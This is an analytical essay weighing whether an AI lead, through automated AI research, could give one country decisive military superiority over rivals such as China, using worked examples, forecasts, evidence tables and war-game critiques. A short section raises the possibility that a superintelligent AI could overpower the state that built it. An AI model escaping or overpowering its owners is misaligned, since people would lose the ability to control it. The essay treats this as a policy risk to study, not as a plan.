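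Allison and Schmidt argued instead that China would pull ahead over about a decade by applying known methods more widely. Under the superintelligence claim, a country with fewer drones, slower procurement and worse data today could still win if its researchers were slightly earlier to build an AI that could take over their research, because its lead would then grow. The wars in Ukraine and Iran are weak evidence against this claim, since neither side in either war had such an AI.

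### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave the best-known military version in 2024, in Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of a long series of essays. His argument has five steps:

1. AI learns to do AI research. Its owner can run as many copies as its chips allow, day and night, and each improved version helps to build the next.
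2. A short lead comes to cover a great deal of progress. A few months could separate AI at roughly human level from AI far above it.
3. The leading country sets its AI to work on weapons and gets through a century of military technology in less than a decade.
4. Robots take over the factories, so the country can also make the new weapons in enormous numbers. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of drones.
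5. The country can then destroy a rival's forces with few losses. He thinks this would probably include nuclear forces, because better sensors would find submarines and factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. He notes that the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Biddle argues that Iraqi mistakes made the coalition's technology far more deadly.

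Aschenbrenner's arithmetic roughly works for a lead of one to three years. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the ordinary pace, so such a lead would equal 10 to 30 years of ordinary progress. But he also thinks that a lead of "mere months" could be enough, and the Gulf War comparison doesn't support that. At ten times the ordinary pace, three months would equal two and a half years of progress. To open a gap like the one in the Gulf War, 20 to 30 years, in three months, research would have to run at 80 to 120 times the ordinary pace. For this version of the claim, he relies instead on weapons that need little or no building, such as hacking that shuts down a rival's armed forces, small swarms of drones that threaten its leaders, and new biological weapons.

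### What three months would buy

Suppose a new weapon needs 30 months of research at the normal pace and 24 months to build. Country A's AI makes research ten times faster, and country B's AI reaches the same level three months later. The table counts months from A's breakthrough.

| | Only research speeds up | Research and production both speed up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A finishes the design | 3 | 3 |
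| A has its first weapon | 27 | 5.4 |
| B finishes an equivalent design | 6 | 6 |
| B has its first weapon | 30 | 8.4 |

Without AI, A would have needed 54 months, so faster research alone halves the time. But A spends 24 of its 27 months building, and during those two years B can spy on the project, prepare countermeasures or attack the factory. A's design will also be out of date when it leaves the factory, because research will have made another 20 years' worth of progress at the ordinary pace.

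In both columns, A is the only country with the weapon for three months, but the columns differ in how many weapons A can make in that time. If its factories also run ten times faster, they make as much in three months as they ordinarily would in 30, and A might have a large force before B has a single weapon. So the claim depends on automated production about as much as on automated research, unless the weapon is software.

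Production might speed up. Pimpale expects that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth by the mid-2030s. But existing workers and machines would have to build the first robot factories. In the Second World War, Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941 and did not reach a rate of one B-24 an hour until 1944, even though the government wanted aircraft as quickly as possible.

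Research has physical steps too. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. If half of A's 30 months of research were calculation and half were physical tests that AI could not shorten, the design would take 16.5 months instead of three. B would finish three months after A, and A would gain much less extra progress from its lead.

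An OpenAI paper on international security uses a hypothetical case to show how science could outpace military construction. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, then before the last submarine's first patrol, the science would already be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected at the end of that submarine's service life. A navy would still have to turn that knowledge into sensors and deploy them.

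### How a lead could grow

If both countries follow the same path three months apart, the lead stays at three months, but the amount of progress made in three months changes. The lead grows only if the country behind moves more slowly than the leader did at the same stage.

Computing power could make this happen. Suppose A has enough chips to run research at ten times the ordinary pace, while B, with the same software but fewer chips, manages five. B then needs six months to cover what A covered in three, so the lead doubles. A could also stop selling access to its best models. Chinese companies could then no longer distill them and would have to make the advances themselves or steal them.

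Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the important algorithms, some of which a researcher could explain in an hour's call. He warned that it could also steal the parameters of an AI that does research and immediately start its own rapid progress. He was arguing for better security, but his argument is also a reason to doubt that the lead would last, because a country whose advantage is largely stored in a file could lose much of it in one theft.

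### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Some evidence now supports the first step of the argument. The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, interviewed Anthropic employees and studied internal data over eleven weeks. It estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

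Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3 times than the estimated 2. METR relied mainly on an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

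A doubling is far less than the tenfold speed in the example, and would make a three-month lead equivalent to six months of progress at the earlier pace. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on METR's report, lists among its conclusions that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, which then do the same.

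Google DeepMind gave a different account of its own work in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed one unusually strong model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

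In an interview published on November 29, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The article uses the term loosely, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models. Such help could be very useful without yet changing the trend that Google measured in October, so Kavukcuoglu's remark may be compatible with the October report. His remark is also one executive's opinion, while the report contained measurements.

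OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracked, among other things, how much the company's researchers use coding agents, how many experiments they run and how much code they change. It describes the agents' performance as uneven. These counts can rise without leading to better models, since a researcher with an agent might run twice as many experiments and learn little from the extra ones.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario "AI 2027", makes forecasts instead of measuring current progress. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the authors expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Their estimates of the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65%. Previously, even the author with the shortest timeline had given only a 50%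 chance that AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive before 2029. But their main evidence for the change was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. That estimate is probably METR's, and if so, the forecast and METR's assessment are not independent reasons to expect fast progress.

The military claim depends on whether one country accelerates and the other does not. Chinese models stayed a few months behind the best American ones during the year in which METR found this acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, the same lag in months now represents about twice the difference in capability. But the lag is still a matter of months, and nothing published so far shows it growing uncontrollably.

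### Why a lead might not be decisive

Mateusz, who researched the question at Convergence Analysis, says that arguments for a race often support the claim that a technology giving decisive strategic advantage is possible, but take for granted that the United States can get it soon. He also points out that great superiority does not ensure control. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but did not get the governments it wanted, or could not keep them in power.

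A more extreme example in his essay is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have Stone Age technology and drive outsiders away, despite repeated attempts at peaceful contact. This example is less persuasive, because India could quickly occupy the island if it were willing to harm the people there and had anything to gain. It does show that an advantage depends on how much harm the stronger side will accept. A government that wanted only to destroy a rival's forces would need a much smaller advantage than one that wanted to govern the rival's country.

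Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, argues in his Foreign Affairs essay *The Myth of the AI Race* that neither the United States nor China can achieve true dominance. He thinks the competition has split into several contests that don't all favour the same country. These include the best models, computing power, influence over the technology other countries use, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%. But Chinese companies could spread cheaper, slightly less advanced AI more widely and put more of it into machines. Kahl thought this more likely after President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its second most powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. He expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which each country leads in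 some areas and neither wins overall.

Kahl's account fits the AI of early 2026 well. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner, who predicts that superintelligence would design better robots and factories, extending the leader's advantage from one contest to the others. On that view, the most important number in Kahl's essay is the seven-to-one ratio in computing power. But Kahl has a good reply, based on the worked example. A country that started with more factories and robots could begin producing the new weapons sooner, even if it got the design three months later. If China could build the weapon in 18 months and the United States needed 24, China would still have it first.

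Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, accepts that AI is important but doubts that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage. In his 2025 annual letter, quoted in Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, he judges that Chinese laboratories are close enough behind American ones to build superintelligence soon after they do. Unless the advantage is "decisive immediately", he writes, the United States may be no more able to keep a monopoly on superintelligence than it was on the atomic bomb. He would rather see the country build power plants, revive manufacturing and get companies to use AI well.

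Sam Roggeveen, who runs the Lowy Institute's security programme, agrees only in part. He notes that the race for the bomb mattered enormously in the Second World War, because the war would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built it first. Who came second or third mattered less in the Cold War. His distinction moves the focus from the technology to the government that has it. A government already fighting for survival would use a new weapon at once, while one in a long rivalry might spend its three months deciding what to do.

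In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on any limit to what AI can do. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence.

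The chasm affects how to read METR's result, which concerns well-specified tasks. Software can check thousands of times a day whether a program runs or a proof is correct, but nobody can check a plan for invading an island that way. If Kapoor and his co-authors are right, AI could speed up AI research enormously and do much less for strategy or command. Weapons design probably lies in between, since engineers can simulate a wing accurately but have to guess how an enemy will respond to the aircraft.

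The argument about organisations resembles Ding's view that militaries take decades to absorb a general technology. Michael Horowitz applied it to AGI in his interview with Schneider. He doubts that a country will "have" AGI at a single moment, because people keep moving the definition. He also warns that American companies could make the breakthroughs while the American government is slow to use them, in which case China might reach AGI later but benefit from it sooner. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise expects AGI to bring military advantages but thinks both their size and the benefit of being first are easy to overstate.

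Believers would answer that a superintelligence could do the planning, training and rewriting itself, so it would not have to wait for an organisation to absorb it, as an ordinary technology does. But someone with authority would still have to hand over that work, and a government might reasonably be slow to let a newly acquired system command its generals, even if it were much cleverer than they are.

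CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, written by Jacob Stokes and published in August 2026, argues that possessing AGI would not automatically lead to geopolitical dominance. It describes five mechanisms by which the United States or China might gain or lose power as AGI develops, including loss of control over the AI. But Stokes does not dismiss the danger of coming second, and he wants the US government to prepare extreme measures in case China is about to develop AGI first.

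### Sabotage as a deterrent

In 2025 Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a way for rivals to prevent any country from winning outright. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. If one country makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, bomb the data centres. This threat would deter countries from making such a bid. The three think this already describes relations between the AI powers, because such projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

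Sabotage only has to delay the leader, whereas a disarming nuclear strike fails if it misses a few launchers. If the leader is three months ahead and an attack delays it by four, the lead is gone, even if most of its chips survive. Aschenbrenner himself expects countries to be strongly tempted to disable a rival's computing clusters before the rival pulls irreversibly ahead.

Knowing when to act is harder under the sabotage proposal than under mutual assured destruction, where a country retaliates after an attack that nobody could miss. A country planning sabotage has to act before the danger arrives, based on what it thinks a rival's software will soon be able to do. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but the pictures look the same whether its chips are running a chatbot or training a superintelligence.

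Horowitz said that before attacking to stop a rival's AGI, a country would have to believe that AGI is a finish line, that there is no benefit in coming second, and that it knows what to hit and when. He doubts all three. A government with even slight doubts would probably try to catch up instead of starting a war with a nuclear power. He was discussing a surprise military attack, so his objection is weaker against covert sabotage, which is cheaper and easier to deny. But he thinks people also overestimate cyberattacks, since states and criminals are probably attacking AI companies every day, the companies' networks are well defended, and even Stuxnet was very difficult to carry out.

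*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Stokes brought the idea closer to policy in September 2026 by urging the United States to start preparing for attacks on Chinese data centres. He wanted agencies to work out what intelligence they would need before taking such a step. According to the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, he admitted that the US government had for decades not organised itself to steal technological secrets. The same article quotes the arms analyst William Hartung, who said that attacking data centres over how China might use them in future would be extremely reckless, and warned of a war between two nuclear powers.

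Because American companies lead, China currently has more reason than the United States to consider sabotage. An American threat to stop a Chinese bid for dominance would also give China a precedent for attacking American data centres, and both governments would find it hard to tell such a bid from an ordinary commercial project. The threat might encourage the leading country to hurry, or to hide its research underground, to finish before anyone attacks.

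Lawfare published a related argument that nuclear deterrence, not AGI itself, remains the most important element of the race. If deterrence holds, a rival has less reason to risk war to stop the winner. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) includes conflicting views on whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive weapons within reach of more people. Wider access to such weapons would be dangerous, but it would hardly give one country supremacy.

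### Whether the leader could control what it built

A country gains military superiority from a superintelligence only if the AI does what the country wants. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, raises this point in response to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had argued that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a country strong.

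The objection applies most to the strongest version of the claim. An AI that only improves missiles gives its owner a modest advantage and poses little danger of taking power, but one that could defeat a nuclear-armed state within months might also be able to defeat the state that built it. Mateusz adds that an AI might be able to destabilise the world without being reliable enough to win a war for either side. Doubting that AI would give one country a decisive strategic advantage is therefore no reason to think the technology is safe.

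Aschenbrenner accepts that controlling superintelligence would be a severe problem and uses this to argue for a large lead. A country well ahead could pause for six months to check that its AI was safe, or move computing power from making the AI stronger to making it more trustworthy. He thinks a lead of about two years would allow this, while a lead of two months would leave no margin. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would have it offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

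If the United States were three months ahead and paused for six months while China kept going, it would end up three months behind. Sullivan estimated the American lead in October 2026 at about six months, so the same pause would erase even that lead.

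## What evidence would tell the positions apart

Most news about military AI can fit any of the three positions. When a strong new model comes out, those who believe AI could give one country decisive superiority see a lead opening, those who expect AI to spread see something rivals will soon have, and sceptics see another demonstration that may fail in combat. News can settle the argument only where the three groups expect different things.

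### Predictions that differ

The table lists ten things an observer could measure and what each position predicts for them. Its last column shows whether enough evidence existed by December 2026 to check the predictions. The figure for China's nuclear arsenal comes from Brookings' *Who holds the advantage?* (2026), in which three specialists compare the American and Chinese armed forces.

| Observation | If AI is decisive | If AI spreads until rivals are level | If AI is overhyped | By December 2026 |
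| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Losses when uncrewed forces fight crewed ones in unscripted exercises | Uncrewed side wins heavily, even after the other side adapts | Wins heavily at first, then less | Loses once jamming starts | Not yet seen: public tests are mostly duels between single aircraft |
| Time from a model's release to routine use in units | Weeks in one country, years in its rival | Falls in both | Stays at years | Partly seen: the Pentagon integrated one model in four days, but that is access, not training |
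| How long an innovation works before the enemy counters it | Longer than the war | Months, and shrinking | There is little to counter | Partly seen: about a year for guided rockets and cable-controlled drones in Ukraine, neither of which needs AI |
| Gap between the best American and Chinese models | Grows | Stays at months, or closes | Makes no difference in combat | Seen: a few months, with no sustained growth |
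| What navies and air forces stop buying | Carriers and crewed fighters | Some of these, over decades | Uncrewed jets | Not yet seen: China wants more carriers, and the US is adding uncrewed jets to crewed ones |
| How nuclear powers hide and command their forces | The weaker power makes sudden changes out of fear of AI | All adapt gradually | AI changes nothing | Partly seen: China is expanding its arsenal fivefold by 2035, according to Brookings, but began before the current AI models |
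| New units and doctrine | One power rebuilds its forces years before its rival | The main powers do so at about the same time | Old units get new names | Partly seen: China has created an Information Support Force |
| Weapons that finish an attack without a human link | Common on one side only | Common on both sides | Rare | Partly seen: both sides in Ukraine have them, but people still fly most drones by hand, according to Wang and colleagues |
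| A war between a power with advanced AI and a weaker country | The weaker country gives in | It loses battles, then adapts | AI makes little difference | Seen: targeting became faster, but Iran has not given in |
| A nuclear-armed rival gives up something vital under threat | Yes | No | No | Not yet seen |

Exercises and combat results mostly test whether AI is overhyped. An easy win for an uncrewed force in an exercise would surprise sceptics, but it would fit both the view that AI is decisive and the view that it spreads to rivals. Telling those two views apart requires evidence of how long the advantage lasts against a capable rival. So far the evidence favours the view that AI spreads, though much of it concerns rockets and cables rather than AI, and the gap between American and Chinese models could still start to grow.

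Changes in military purchases are hard to attribute to AI. In 1996 the United States sent two aircraft carriers towards Taiwan to make China back down. The Belfer Center's *The Great Military Rivalry* considers a repeat highly unlikely, because China's DF-21 and DF-26 missiles could now sink the carriers. If the US Navy stopped buying carriers, those missiles would be enough to explain the decision, even without AI.

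China's continued buying of carriers is ambiguous evidence too. In *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (1966), Andrew Marshall observed that armed forces tend to copy their opponents. When a rival buys bombers, for example, they buy more bombers instead of air defences. He thought planners did this partly to avoid the uncertain work of calculating how a war would go. China may therefore want carriers partly because the United States has them.

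### How far one observation should move an estimate

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much an observation should change a belief. Suppose that, out of 1,000 imagined futures, someone expects AI to be decisive in 200, to spread until rivals are level in 400, and to prove overhyped in 400.

Suppose an uncrewed force heavily defeats a good crewed one in an unscripted exercise. To illustrate with invented numbers, the chance of this result might be 60% if AI is decisive, 35% if it spreads and 5% if it is overhyped.

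| | Decisive | Spreads | Overhyped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Futures at the start | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Futures with this exercise result | 120 | 140 | 20 |
| Share of the futures with this result | 43% | 50% | 7% |

The result occurs in 60% of the futures where AI is decisive and in 20% of the others (160 of 800). Because it is three times as likely if AI is decisive, it raises the probability of that view from 20% to about 43%. But it also raises the probability that AI spreads from 40% to 50%, so that view remains the most likely. The exercise mainly provides evidence against the sceptics' view.

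Further evidence is easier to add using odds. A 20% chance that AI is decisive is odds of 1 to 4. An observation that is three times as likely if AI is decisive as if it is not triples those odds to 3 to 4, or about 43%. A second, independent observation of the same strength triples them again to 9 to 4, or about 69%.

That second observation would be harder to find. A similar result from another country's exercise would raise the figure only to 59%, because most of the remaining alternatives are futures in which AI works well and spreads, and those would likely produce the same result. Reaching 69% would take evidence that would be surprising if AI spreads, such as a weapon that a capable rival still can't counter after three years. The observations must also be independent, so a general's speech about the first exercise wouldn't count as a second one.

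If the exercise took place but the uncrewed force did not win by a wide margin, the chance that AI is decisive would fall from 20% to 11%.

### Why papers, patents and parades barely count

A country that invests heavily in AI will publish many papers and file many patents whether or not AI is decisive in war. Suppose the chance that China leads in highly cited papers is 90% if AI is decisive and 85% if it isn't. Seeing China lead then raises a 20% probability that AI is decisive to just under 21%. More indicators of this kind don't help much, because the same spending produces most of them.

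Benchmark scores are more useful, since leading in AI is the first of the five conditions for disarming or coercing a nuclear power. But all three positions are compatible with models that improve every month. A growing gap between two countries' scores would be evidence of a lasting lead, while a record score that a rival matches within a few months would be closer to evidence against one.

Military parades are weak evidence that AI is decisive because a government can display weapons that don't work. Suppose the probability that AI is decisive starts at 20%, and one country has a working drone swarm in 60% of the futures where AI is decisive and 20% of the others. If it stages a display whenever it has a working swarm, and only then, a display raises the probability to 43%. If it also stages a display half of the time when it has no working swarm, the probability rises only to 25%.

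Exercises are better evidence than parades or purchasing requests. Wang and colleagues suggest watching the PLA's exercises and its use of new uncrewed systems, because using these systems in realistic conditions is the best way for the PLA to collect the data its AI lacks. They also suggest looking for officers on loan to civilian construction projects, where some Chinese researchers want them to learn to work with AI.

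### Comparing two sides in a likely war

Marshall complained in 1966 that most estimates of military power were just lists of soldiers, ships and aircraft. Such lists don't show how one country's forces would perform against another's in a particular place. In 1940, Germany quickly defeated French and British forces that looked roughly equal to its own. Marshall added that calculations usually assume both sides use their forces equally well, which is seldom true.

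He later founded the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment and directed it for 42 years, according to *Surviving and Shaping Long-Term Competitions*. Net assessment compares two sides' forces in a likely war, including how each would respond to the other. Bracken (2006), in *Net Assessment*, explains the name by analogy with a company's net profit. Just as revenue doesn't show how a company is doing until someone subtracts the costs, one side's plans mean little without the opponent's.

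A net assessment of AI would estimate how much a six-month lead in models would help, for example, an American crew hunting submarines near Taiwan, given how the Chinese navy would respond. *Net Technical Assessment* (Schmid, Ohlandt and Cochran, 2024) proposes a version of the method for single technologies. It connects what a country has shown it can do to a military task in a specific scenario, which a patent count does not do.

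Even a good method fails if the analyst lacks a crucial fact. In the 1950s RAND's analysts overestimated the Soviet nuclear threat because they didn't know that Soviet bombers had unreliable engines. Many of the aircraft would have broken down over the Arctic, Bracken writes, but the few intelligence officials who knew this couldn't tell the analysts. Readers at the Pentagon had no reason to suspect that the analysis was missing anything. Someone who counts Chinese drones today could likewise overestimate the threat if the drones' software had flaws that the analyst didn't know about.

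Secrecy also makes it hard to learn from an absence of evidence. In the drone swarm example, suppose the country hides two out of three working swarms and stages no displays. Seeing no swarm would then lower the estimated chance that AI is decisive from 20% to only 18%. If the country always showed what it had, the estimate would fall to 11%.

Believers can add that expert opinion often lags behind changes in power. In October 1941 the journalist John Gunther wrote that everyone knew Britain was the strongest military power in Asia. Within months, Japan proved this wrong. If AI had already given one country a decisive advantage, most experts might not have noticed.

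The Pentagon may now be less able to notice such evidence. Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed in March 2025, with the stated intention of rebuilding it (Bertuca, 2025, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*). In August 2026 the Department of Defense's *Key Officials* (2026) listed Net Assessment under former and disestablished positions, though other offices could be doing similar work.

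### Wars, war games and exercises

Combat is the most realistic test, but recent wars were poor tests because the United States was far stronger than Iran, and neither Russia nor Ukraine held a large lead in AI for long. Michael O'Hanlon, one of the Brookings specialists, notes that even the United States has no combat experience against an equal opponent.

Analysts therefore use war games, in which people play the two sides and see the consequences of their decisions. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) argues that games can indicate what might happen and why, but can't predict it. Rubel, who ran the war-gaming department at the US Naval War College, distinguishes games that follow fixed rules from those in which umpires decide the results. Umpires sometimes choose results that lead to the situation the organisers want to study, so he thinks such games can't show who would win.

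A Naval War College game in 2000 shows how a war game's design can determine its conclusion. The scenario made fast decisions necessary to avoid terrible losses. A small group playing the national leadership approved actions quickly, partly under pressure from the game's directors, and the American side struck first and won easily. The organisers concluded that networks which speed up decisions were a very good thing. Rubel rejects this because the national leadership in the game was so unrealistic. A game about AI could easily make the same mistake if it doesn't allow for a president who wants more time to decide.

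Even in a wargame with fixed rules, the designer has to decide how much AI helps, perhaps by raising one side's hit rate from 50% to 70%. The game can then show what follows from that advantage, but not whether AI really provides it. Such a game is useful for testing different hit rates. If the invasion of Taiwan fails at every rate from 50% to 80%, better targeting probably doesn't decide the war in that game, though the result also depends on the other rules.

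Luck and players' behaviour can also skew a war game's result. In one game that Rubel describes, a small fleet badly damaged a larger one after about five lucky dice rolls in a row, which should happen about once in 3,000 tries. Most games are played only once, so nobody can tell whether the result was typical. Players also take more risks than real commanders because nobody will die, so games are especially weak evidence about whether a government would risk nuclear retaliation.

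Some distortions come from the people who pay for or run the wargames. *Defense Analysis* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes a game run by an aerospace contractor. Officers suspected that the contractor was using it to promote systems it sold. In another game, the organisers didn't know about certain underwater capabilities, so they couldn't judge the players' moves properly. Officials also worried that the Pentagon's own game designers might avoid results that would embarrass their superiors.

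War games can still reveal a flaw in a plan that nobody had considered. An essay in War on the Rocks compares rejecting them for lack of data to criticising a historian for not using statistics. In *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds* (Gordon, 2023), Becca Wasser, who headed the gaming lab at CNAS, advised combining games with other research before using them to argue for a new capability.

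Exercises with real forces are more realistic, but their organisers can also protect a favoured result. In the 2002 American exercise Millennium Challenge, the retired general Paul Van Riper led the enemy side and sank 16 US warships in a simulation. The organisers refloated them and then restricted what his forces could do. Peacetime exercises also can't include all the jamming expected in a war, because it would disrupt airliners and phones.

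### Tests that armed forces could run in peacetime

The most useful test would measure how much a lead in AI helps in battle. Two forces would fight with the same drones and sensors and similar crews, one using current software and the other a version from a year earlier. They would swap software between battles so that the better crew didn't always have the newer version. If the side with the newer software won 15 of 20 battles, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because it would do that well only about 2% of the time if the software made no difference. Winning four of five would be much weaker evidence, because luck alone would produce a result at least that good about 19% of the time.

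The organisers should then give the losing side three months to find a countermeasure and repeat the battles. It would support the view that AI is decisive if the newer software kept winning by as much, and the view that AI spreads if its advantage disappeared. They should also try software only three to six months older, since that is closer to the current gap between the United States and China.

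| Test | Who could run it | What they could publish | What they should keep secret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New software against older software | An air force or navy, with independent referees | Rules, number of battles and share won | Tactics and software faults |
| Time needed to counter a new weapon | A permanent opposing team, rewarded for success | Days until the weapon's success rate halves | The countermeasure |
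| Time from a model's release to a unit that can use it well | GAO, using Pentagon records | Typical and longest times | Names of units and networks |
| Finding missile launchers among decoys | Intelligence agencies and defence laboratories | Probably only that the test took place | Detection rates and sensors |

Publishing results has some precedent. GAO reported in 2023 that the Marine Corps planned to release unclassified versions of its main war-game reports within 90 days. The results would be more useful if they included the assumptions and the number of runs, so outsiders could see whether the rules favoured one side.

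The Pentagon also has an independent testing office, which Congress created in 1983 after scandals including the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. It would be the obvious body to judge between the positions, but Hegseth cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to a U.S. Senate (2026) letter from members of Congress who want him to reverse the decision. The number of weapons programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173, and by the end of July 2026 its unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. The letter is hostile to Hegseth, but its figures on staff and programmes come from a GAO audit. Hegseth said in his order that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

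These cuts make it harder to learn whether military AI works. CSET listed dependable testing as one sign that AI might be close to transforming a military, because a force that plans to rely widely on AI needs to know how it performs.

Tests of whether AI can find nuclear weapons would be the hardest to make public. The United States could hide launchers and decoys on a test range and have its software search for the launchers. If it announced that the software found nearly all of them, China would have a reason to build more decoys or put its missiles on higher alert, but China might not believe an announcement that the detection rate was low.
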